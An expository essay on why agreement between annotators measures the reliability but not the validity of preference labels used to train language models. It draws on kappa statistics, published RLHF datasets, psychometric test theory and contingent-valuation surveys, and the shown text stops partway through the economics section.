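# Why inter-annotator agreement does not establish the validity of preference labels

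## What preference labels are and how agreement between annotators is measured

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which responses are better, recorded as preference labels. To produce a label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it. The label records which response the annotator judged better, or which one received the higher score. Public datasets of these labels contain from about a thousand pairs to more than a hundred thousand. The papers that describe them usually report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators gave the same item the same label, or how close their labels were. Many developers treat this figure as a measure of the data's quality. For example, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, refers to "annotation quality, measured by inter-annotator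 agreement".

### From a judgment to a reward

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no comparable test can decide which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that developers use preferences in such cases.

Procedures for collecting preference labels vary widely. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic largely left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers' intuition, and it discarded comparisons marked with the weakest available preference strength. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow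 instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

For HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response separately on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes, and the difference between two responses' scores implies a preference. The same annotators also compared the responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists seven options: either response could be slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. The researchers used this forced choice, with no option for a tie, to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences.

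The labels then train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

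When several annotators judge the same pair, developers commonly train on the majority vote, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverging Preferences*. Training then treats a pair on which three annotators agreed the same as one on which they split two to one. Only the agreement statistic retains information about the split, which is one reason to examine how researchers calculate it.

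### Percent agreement, kappa and the problem of chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement. If two annotators label 100 pairs and make the same choice on 73 of them, they agree 73% of the time. With more annotators, percent agreement is the average over every pair of annotators who labelled the same item. It does not correct for chance, and two people who toss coins will agree on about half of all two-way choices.

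Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept their own overall label frequencies but assigned labels without regard to the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Zero means no more agreement than the frequencies alone would produce, and a negative value means less.

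When annotators assigning preference labels choose each side equally often, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If A is the observed agreement, kappa is then (A − 0.5)/0.5, or 2A − 1, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of long research reports and found 71.4% agreement. The formula gives 0.428, which is exactly the value they report for Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators.

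Converting raw agreement to kappa can change how a result sounds. OpenAI described agreement of roughly 73% among its InstructGPT annotators as "quite high". On the scale many researchers use to describe kappa, values between 0.41 and 0.60 are "moderate".

Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators agree on almost every item, if one label is much more common than the other. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked two annotators to check 400 situations for *PairPref*, a benchmark of whether assistants know when to apply a remembered user preference. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. The first annotator rejected three situations and the second rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. If they had judged independently at the same rates, both would accept with probability 0.9925 × 0.985 and both would reject with probability 0.0075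 × 0.015, giving an expected agreement of 97.77%. Observed agreement is slightly lower than this, so kappa is about −0.01.

These are judgments of benchmark items, not preference labels, but the arithmetic is the same. On another question in the same check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of exactly zero. On a third question, both annotators accepted every pair, so expected agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined, because it was zero divided by zero.

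Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions, which is more careful than calling this a defect of kappa. The distinction matters if the purpose of the check was to find bad requests, because the two annotators never agreed that a request was bad.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about AI agents that disclose private details, provides a milder case. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something relevant. Raw agreement was similar on the two questions (78.4% and 75.8%), but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked 16.5% of responses as omitting anything, so they would agree about 72% of the time by chance.

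Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance but resists this effect. With two categories, it keeps the form of kappa but sets expected agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one category. At an even split, expected agreement is 0.5 and AC1 equals kappa. As one category becomes more dominant, expected agreement falls towards zero and AC1 approaches the raw percent agreement. For the 400 *PairPref* judgments, AC1 is about 0.98. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting kappa together with percent agreement and a measure such as AC1. This seems right, since kappa is −0.01 and AC1 is 0.98 for the same judgments, and both are calculated correctly. Some researchers instead use prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is 2A − 1 whatever the category frequencies. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of annotations,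 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.067 and an adjusted kappa of 0.853.

The choice between these coefficients matters little for plain two-way preferences, because neither option is usually much more common than the other. It matters when one label is rare, as in judgments of whether a response is unsafe, which annotators often make alongside a preference.

Graded scales need a further adjustment because a score of 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which *TripleGrader* (2026) describes for a grading platform, weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

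Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that a random reshuffling of everyone's labels would produce. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered scales, and it corrects for small samples.

### Agreement rates in published datasets

Agreement rates vary widely across preference datasets. MultiPref, one of the most closely studied, has 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair received four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents Nvidia's larger successor to HelpSteer2, with more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. Newer datasets cover specialised material, including generated video (*Reward Lightning*, 2026) and legal questions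 (*LegalRewardBench*, 2026). The older agreement figures in *Safe RLHF* (2023) are useful because they compare different questions about the responses.

| Dataset | What the figure compares | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assistant data, 2022 | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
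| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors with each other | 72.6% (training group), 77.3% (separate group) | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% | *Safe RLHF* |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Differences between 1–5 scores, all annotations kept | weighted kappa 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Four annotators, ties allowed, all annotations kept | weighted kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
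| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Six-point preferences, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |
| Research reports, 2026 | Experts, overall preference | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Lv and colleagues |
| PrivacyAlign, 2026 | Online annotators, overall preference | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 | Tamber and colleagues |
| Reward Lightning, 2026 | Video pairs, after calibration rounds | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 | *Reward Lightning* |
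| LegalRewardBench, 2026 | Double-blind check of 5% of pairs | about 80% | *LegalRewardBench* |

The figures in this table are not comparable enough to rank. The Anthropic figure measures agreement between crowdworkers and the company's own researchers rather than among crowdworkers. The legal check covered only about 67 pairs, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time when judging helpfulness alone, 66.53% when judging safety alone, and 61.65% when combining everything into one preference.

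Filtering has the largest effect on measured agreement, as the HelpSteer2 collection shows. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation, derived preferences from the scores and obtained a kappa of 0.389. For the direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues report a raw weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878, so the same labelling project can yield a kappa of 0.39 or 0.88. Dropping labels that disagree raises agreement whether or not those labels were mistaken, though some of the discarded annotations were surely careless. HelpSteer3-Preference reached its 0.890 after similar filtering.

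Measured agreement also depends on the response format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's data in two ways, once by rating each response alone and once by choosing between the two. Weighted kappa was slightly higher for the ratings (0.48) than for the graded preferences (0.43). However, two students picked the same side or both declared a tie less often with the ratings (54%) than with the direct choices (59%). If a tie counts as compatible with either side, agreement is again higher for the ratings (86%) than for the direct choices (81%).

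A tie option also lowers the agreement expected by chance. In the direct comparisons, students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so they would agree about 36% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 59% therefore gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.36. In a forced choice between two equally common options, 59% agreement would give a kappa of 0.18.

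### What developers use agreement for

One use of agreement is to screen annotators. The vendor for HelpSteer2 removed annotations from people whom it deemed untrusted or who consistently had low agreement with others. The video project behind *Reward Lightning* repeated its calibration rounds until agreement stabilised before starting formal labelling. It also planted test pairs among the real ones and discarded the data of any annotator who failed them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its crowdworkers in 2022 by the quality of their writing in conversation and measured agreement only afterwards. At OpenAI, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other less often than a separate group who had not taken one (72.6% against 77.3%).

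Agreement also determines which items stay in the data. When helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 differed widely, two more annotators rated the sample, and it was removed if the scores still differed widely. This last step removed about 10% of the samples, and roughly half of all annotations were excluded across all stages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can come from subjectivity or individual preference as well as from misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref to causes such as style and unclear prompts, so deleting contested items removes much more than annotator errors.

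Agreement between annotators also serves as a standard for how closely a model should match human labels. Developers need such a standard because they increasingly rely on AI judges, which are language models that score or compare responses in place of people. *LegalRewardBench* finds agreement of around 80% both between humans and its automatic annotation and among humans themselves. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement among their experts as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels, and their own model reaches 65.68%.

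The reasoning is that a model cannot be expected to predict a person's choice better than another person can. This is a sensible rough guide, but it does not hold strictly because the labels in that dataset are majority votes. All the experts agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. If they split two to one on the rest, an average expert matched the majority, which includes that expert's own vote, about 86% of the time. A model that learned what most experts prefer could therefore exceed 71.4%. Anthropic found something similar in 2022. Its largest preference model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers whose choices had trained it.

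Screening, filtering and ceilings all rest on the assumption that labels people agree on are better. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measurement captures the intended quality. Agreement rates are evidence about reliability. The question about validity is how strongly annotators' agreement that one response is better supports the conclusion that it is better in the sense the developer intended.

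## Reliability and validity in the theory of psychological measurement

Long before anyone collected preference labels, psychologists faced the question of whether consistent scores on a mental test showed that it measured what it was meant to measure. A pupil might get nearly the same score on an intelligence test twice even if the score mostly reflected reading speed. Psychologists developed classical test theory to deal with scores that change when a test is repeated, and it also lets researchers calculate how much a test's reliability and validity can differ.

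### What a true score contains

In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

$$X = T + E$$

Suppose an annotator rates a response 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. If a very large number of annotators from the same pool rated it under the same instructions, their ratings would settle on some average, say 3.6. That average is the true score, and this annotator's error is 0.4. Errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores, so the two variances add up. Reliability is the true-score share of the total:

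$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Nobody can observe T directly. But if two annotators make independent errors, anything their scores have in common must come from T, and the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability. This is why agreement counts as evidence of reliability. (Correlation and agreement differ slightly, because an annotator who always scores one point lower than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague and never agrees.)

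The name "true score" is misleading. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, point out that a true score is only the expected observed score, so every test measures its own true score perfectly. If all annotators overrate responses that sound confident, the long-run average includes the overrating. Adding annotators would make the estimate of that average more precise without removing the bias.

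What counts as error also depends on what the researcher repeats. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff distinguishes stability (one person repeats the work), replicability (different people do it independently) and accuracy (someone compares it with a trusted standard). An annotator with a lasting personal dislike of bullet points will label consistently on a retest but agree less with colleagues. If the whole pool dislikes bullet points, stability and replicability will both be high, and only an accuracy check could reveal the problem.

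### Consistent bias and unbiased noise

The true score therefore has two parts. One reflects the construct, which is the quality the label is meant to measure, such as helpfulness. The other is shared bias, an error that annotators have in common. If C, S and E stand for the variances due to the construct, shared bias and random error, and the three sources are uncorrelated, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{C + S}{C + S + E} \qquad\qquad \text{correlation with the construct} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C + S + E}}$$

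Shared bias raises reliability as much as the construct does, but it lowers the scores' correlation with the construct as much as random error does. The table compares two invented sets of scores, each with a total variance of 100.

| | Biased but consistent | Unbiased but noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, C | 10 | 30 |
| Shared bias, S | 60 | 0 |
| Random error, E | 30 | 70 |
| Reliability, one annotator | 0.70 | 0.30 |
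| Correlation with construct, one annotator | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Reliability, average of ten | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with construct, average of ten | 0.37 | 0.90 |

A developer who saw only the reliabilities would choose the biased scores, which are much worse than the noisy ones. Averaging widens the gap. The calculation assumes that S is identical for all annotators and E is independent between them, so averaging ten scores leaves the variance of S unchanged and divides the variance of E by ten. The biased average has a variance of 10 + 60 + 3 = 73, of which 10 comes from the construct, so its correlation with the construct is √(10/73) = 0.37. The noisy average has a variance of 30 + 7 = 37 and a correlation of √(30/37) = 0.90. Even with unlimited annotators, the biased average would reach only 0.38, which is lower than the 0.55 for a single noisy annotator.

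In practice, few biases affect all annotators equally, and the part of a bias that varies between annotators behaves like random error and shrinks with averaging. A bias can also correlate with the construct. If responses that sound confident also tend to be more helpful, so that the correlation is 0.3, a single biased annotator's correlation with the construct rises from 0.32 to 0.51. This improvement lasts only as long as the association does, and a model trained on the labels could learn to sound confident without being helpful.

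In an experiment with an AI judge, repeated errors kept a reliability coefficient from falling. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to science questions and gave each a checklist of ten claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it was wrong 4.72% of the time, almost always because it marked an absent claim as present.

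Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, which made up the difference. Zhu considers the near-equality partly a coincidence. KR-20 measures consistency between checklist items rather than between annotators, but repeated errors raise both kinds of consistency, just as true score does.

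Zhu also found that the choice of items can affect reliability more than the choice of judge. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The noisy scores in the table would behave similarly. If the developer replaced close comparisons with obvious ones, so that C rose from 30 to 70 while E stayed at 70, reliability would rise from 0.30 to 0.50 even though the annotators were no more careful.

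### The ceiling on validity

Reliability does limit validity in one direction. Let Q be the construct itself. Random error is uncorrelated with Q, so any covariance between the observed score and Q must come through the true score:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Q) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, Q)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Q} = \mathrm{corr}(T, Q) \times \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \mathrm{corr}(T, Q) \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

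A correlation cannot exceed 1, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Q) \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

High reliability makes high validity possible but does not guarantee it. A score with a reliability of 0.30 can correlate at most 0.55 with the construct, and a score with a reliability of zero cannot correlate with it at all. The noisy scores in the table reach their maximum because their true score is the construct. The biased scores have a reliability of 0.70, so their maximum is √0.70 = 0.84, but their true score correlates only 0.38 with the construct, which reduces their actual correlation to 0.38 × 0.84 = 0.32.

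The ceiling applies to whichever score the developer actually uses. The average of ten noisy annotators correlates 0.90 with the construct, far above the 0.55 that limits each of them, because the average is a different and more reliable score. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability. If ρ is the reliability of one annotator's score, the average of k annotators has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

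With ρ = 0.30, the average of three annotators' labels has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81, so the correlation with the construct can reach 0.75 and 0.90, respectively. A dataset with a low agreement rate can therefore have reliable average labels if many people judged each item. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) accept Cronbach's alpha, another consistency coefficient, as a measure of the reliability of an average, but not of how far individual observers agree.

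The formula correctly predicts that the reliability of the biased scores rises from 0.70 to 0.96. Their correlation with the construct rises only from 0.32 to 0.37. Adding annotators makes scores more repeatable, but how much it improves validity depends on S. Majority votes on two-way choices follow different formulas, but they also reduce the effect of independent errors and not of shared ones.

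### The attenuation paradox

Random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a score and anything else, but reducing that error does not always improve validity. The psychologist Jane Loevinger called this the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea back to Harold Gulliksen in 1945 and an explanation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1946. If all the questions on a test were equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all. The only possible scores would be zero and full marks, so the test would be a poor measure of an ability that varies by degrees.

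Annotators can be treated as test questions. Suppose the difference in quality between two responses follows a bell curve across pairs, and ten annotators each perceive that difference with some independent noise and vote for the response that seems better. If noise makes up 30% of the variance in what they perceive, two annotators agree about 75% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), and the average vote correlates 0.90 with the real difference. Without the noise, they always agree, but the correlation falls to 0.80. Their unanimous votes show only which response is better, whereas noisy annotators' votes also indicate by how much, because they split six to four on close pairs and nine to one on clear ones. The Bradley–Terry model uses such frequencies to estimate how far apart two scores should be.

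The noiseless annotators are still better if the developer needs only the direction of the preference, since they always get it right. This is one reason not to overstate the paradox. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a reply to Loevinger, Lord (1954) argued that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong one to use. With a coefficient suited to curved relationships, the paradox still occurred, but over a smaller range, and Lord thought people exaggerated its importance in real testing. Tucker, quoted in Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, accepted the result in theory but thought it safer in practice for item reliabilities to be too high than too low.

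Narrowing the task is a more ordinary way to gain reliability and lose validity. Telling annotators to prefer the response that cites more sources would remove most disagreement, because anyone can count citations, but the labels would then measure citation counts instead of helpfulness. In the table's terms, E would fall, but S would rise and C would fall.

### What psychologists have meant by validity

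The discussion so far has treated validity as a correlation with the construct. This simplifies the algebra, but the correlation can't be calculated when nobody can observe the construct. In the first half of the twentieth century, testers often used a criterion instead, an independent measure that they trusted more than the test. Borsboom and colleagues give college grades as an example of a criterion for intelligence tests, and object that these tests are supposed to measure intelligence, not grades.

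Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that when no criterion is fully adequate, researchers should state what the construct should and should not be related to, then test those predictions. Their invented example is a test that predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with poor thinking after electric shocks, but not with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the score variance comes from the construct, rather than simply conclude that a test "is valid". That share would be 10% for the biased scores in the table and 30% for the noisy ones.

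"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses the thermometer to show how agreement can help support a measure. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter. Observers agreed well about the mercury. Its readings also gave more regular results, such as stable melting points, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained the expansion. Agreement was therefore one of several reasons to trust the thermometer over the hand. Agreement alone could not have been enough, since observers agree equally well about a barometer, which does not measure temperature.

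Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar" methods, and validity as agreement between attempts to measure it by "maximally different" ones. The two are ends of a continuum, and two annotators who read the same responses on the same screen under the same instructions are very near the reliability end. Their agreement does not show whether their labels reflect the quality of the responses or features of the task that affect both annotators.

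Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples used 1930s data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Classmates' ratings had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.89, but correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with scores for the same traits on a word-association test. The correlations between classmates' ratings of different traits were 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the reliabilities. The children seem to have formed a general impression of each classmate that influenced every rating.

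The word-association test was unreliable, with coefficients of only 0.28 to 0.42, which lowers the correlations between the methods. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this and raises the range to about 0.18 to 0.28, which is still very low for two measures of supposedly the same trait. The fault could lie mainly with the word-association test. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures fail to correlate, the result alone cannot show which measure is wrong, or whether the construct is. But the high correlations between different traits are a problem for the classmates' ratings even if the word-association test is also at fault.

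Agreement across methods can be much better than this. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists, assessment staff's ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.71 with teammates' ratings and 0.48 with the trainees' self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske considered these data typical of the best that personality ratings could offer. Psychologists still work on the method, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a version for modern statistical models.

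Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as an overall judgment about whether evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores. On this view a test is not valid in itself, and the same scores may support one conclusion but not another. Messick named two main threats to validity. A measure can omit important parts of the construct, or it can contain "excess reliable variance" from something irrelevant, which is the quantity S in the table. Messick also warned that people can reasonably dispute what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of broader mathematical competence. Likewise, a warm tone could be part of helpfulness or a distraction from it, and a developer has to decide which before anyone can separate C from S.

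Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this kind of judgment into a procedure. The researcher writes down every inference between a score and the conclusion someone draws from it, then looks for evidence for each. For a preference label, the inferences might run from one annotator's choice to what annotators in general would choose, then to which response is more helpful, and then to how a model should behave. Inter-annotator agreement supports the first inference, but the later ones need other evidence.

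The American testing profession's *Standards* follow Messick in defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The textbook chapter *Validity* quotes that definition and adds that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. Borsboom and colleagues, who disagree with it, think validity has become an umbrella term. They offer a plainer definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Under this definition, whether a test is valid is a separate question from how anyone finds out.

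Whether a test is valid also depends on what "measure" means. If the construct is simply the true score, every test is valid by definition. If measurement means only correlation, almost everything measures almost everything else to some extent. With preference labels, it is tempting to take the first approach and define the construct as whatever annotators choose on average. High reliability would then be enough to establish validity, but the labels would support only the claim that these annotators, working under these instructions, tend to choose the preferred response, not that it is more accurate or more useful.

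### Is reliability a precondition of validity?

The strongest case for giving agreement priority comes from content analysis, in which researchers pay people to sort texts such as newspaper articles and speeches into categories. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that conclusions from such data "can be trusted only after demonstrating their reliability". If two people following the same written instructions produce different data, a reader cannot know what the data describe, and other researchers cannot build on them. Krippendorff admits that accuracy would be stronger evidence than replicability. But measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which is rarely available, and a researcher who already had one for every text would not need people to code them. He also treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity and never as a substitute for it, so his work does not support developers who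 infer quality from agreement.

His conditions for measuring agreement are also strict. Annotators must work independently from written instructions, and the items must be close to a random sample of the data. He warns that recruiting acquaintances, giving undocumented training or settling doubts by discussion will inflate agreement. By these rules, agreement calculated after deleting the contested items, as happened with HelpSteer2, is not evidence about the reliability of the annotators' original labels.

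Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether data come from irreproducible human idiosyncrasies or reflect properties of the material on which others could agree. This distinction does not account for shared bias. A shared response to an irrelevant surface cue, such as confident wording, fits the second description because the wording is a real property of the text and others will react to it in the same way. Krippendorff's guide lists "uncommon prejudices" among the influences that replicability can expose, but replicability cannot expose prejudices that annotators share.

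Reliability sets an upper limit on validity, so a score that does not repeat at all cannot be valid, and an unreliable score can be only weakly valid. This limit applies to the score that someone uses, so it does not justify a fixed minimum for agreement between individuals. Krippendorff's strict standard for alpha is 0.80, and many researchers settle for 0.67. Ten annotators with an individual reliability of 0.30 would fail both standards, but the average of their scores would have a reliability of 0.81 and pass. The strict standard makes more sense where one person's coding will be the final record of each text, which is common in content analysis. It also makes sense for a reward model trained on single labels, to the extent that each label matters separately, although a model trained on many noisy labels can average out some of the error across similar items.

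In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) question the precondition more directly. Researchers usually treat all disagreement as error because they assume that each text has one correct classification. Baden and colleagues argue that some texts give too little information to be classified, some carry several meanings, and some fit more than one category equally well. Pressing annotators to agree on such texts can produce "reliability at the cost of validity".

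They define valid disagreement as disagreement that replicates. If twenty annotators split twelve to eight on an item and a fresh group splits in much the same way, the division is a stable fact about how such people read the item, even though any two of them agree only about half the time. A record of the split would then be reliable in the sense that the ceiling requires, while a single label or a majority vote would hide the split.

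## Stable but biased answers in surveys of what people would pay

Environmental economists also need to know whether consistent answers are correct, and they can sometimes check the answers against what people do with real money. They want to value things that nobody buys or sells. Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* that a person may be willing to give something up to protect a wilderness that nobody will ever visit. No purchase would reveal how much. Contingent valuation estimates this amount with a survey. Researchers describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills, and ask people the most they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a stated cost.

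The method became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The federal government and the state of Alaska commissioned surveys to estimate the public's loss, and Exxon's consultants gathered evidence that such surveys could not measure it. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) count at least 7,500 studies by 2011 that used this method or closely related ones. Because so much money depended on the answers, economists have tested them more thoroughly than anyone has tested preference labels.

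### Variance, bias and three kinds of evidence

A person's true willingness to pay for an improvement is the amount that would leave them exactly as well off as they were without it. If v is the person's wellbeing, P the prices they face, y their income, and Q⁰ and Q¹ the state of the environment before and after, it is the amount W that satisfies

$$v(P, Q^0, y) = v(P, Q^1, y - W)$$

Economists cannot observe W, because they cannot observe indifference, so they judge a survey indirectly. Its reliability depends on variance, or how much the estimated average would change if the survey were repeated, and its validity depends on bias, or how far such averages would lie from the true one. A survey can be reliable even if respondents disagree, because only the average has to repeat, and people with different incomes and tastes have different true values.

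A larger sample makes the average answer more repeatable but doesn't remove a bias that respondents share. The same is true of adding annotators. If people would pay $20 on average but say $27, a larger survey only produces a more precise estimate of the $27.

Economists assess three kinds of validity in these surveys. Content validity depends on the survey procedure, including whether it describes the programme clearly and offers a believable way of paying for it. Construct validity depends on whether answers vary as theory predicts. For example, fewer people should say yes at a higher cost, and richer people should usually offer more. It also includes convergence, where two different methods give similar values. Criterion validity depends on how closely answers match a criterion, usually real payments or real votes. All three are matters of degree, and how much bias is tolerable depends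 on the decision. If even an underestimate of a programme's benefits exceeds its cost, the bias doesn't change the decision.

### Answers that repeat and answers that match cash

Researchers have repeated many contingent valuation surveys and generally found stable values over periods of up to two years. Values also held steady when researchers added an independent control group to check whether people were just remembering their first answers.

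The format of the question can affect whether answers stay stable. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, asked 1,000 Swiss adults about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water, and repeated the questions after 6 and 24 months. When people named their own maximum payment, the average stayed stable. But the values changed significantly when the researchers inferred them from choices between packages of measures and costs. Only 304 people answered the first follow-up and 245 the second, and those more likely to return tended to offer less, so the stable average comes from a selected group.

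Retests are also hard to interpret. A very noisy survey can easily pass because random variation hides a real difference between the two averages. A survey can also be precise and still fail because people's circumstances changed between the two rounds. Spaniards put a lower value on avoiding an oil spill in 2009 than in 2006, but by then Spain was in a deep recession, which could have lowered what people were truly willing to pay.

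None of these retests can detect a steady tendency to overstate. Researchers look for one by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, and they call the gap hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 such comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to obtain both values and expressed willingness to pay in money. Hypothetical values averaged 2.60 times the actual ones, but a few extreme results, one of them above 25, pulled up the mean. The median ratio was 1.35 and the lowest was 0.76. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019), which analyzes 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the typical overstatement at a factor of two.

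The biased answers still predicted actual values well. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, hypothetical values alone accounted for 83% of the variation in actual values, with both on a logarithmic scale. The fit was close partly because the goods varied widely, with actual values from 7 cents to $95.50. Someone could still have used the survey answers to rank the goods well, but a dollar figure drawn from them for a court could have been wrong by a factor of two. In a fuller model, the predicted overstatement was close to zero for a stated value of $10 and reached a factor of two at $32.50.

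### Whether consequences remove the bias

Defenders of contingent valuation reply that many of these experiments tested an unrealistic version of the method. Experimenters often stressed that nobody would have to pay and nothing would happen as a result of the survey, which gave people no reason to answer carefully. Surveys for real policy decisions tell respondents that officials will consider the results. Johnston and colleagues call a survey consequential if respondents see some chance that their answers will affect the decision and that they will have to pay if the policy goes ahead. They call a question incentive compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully.

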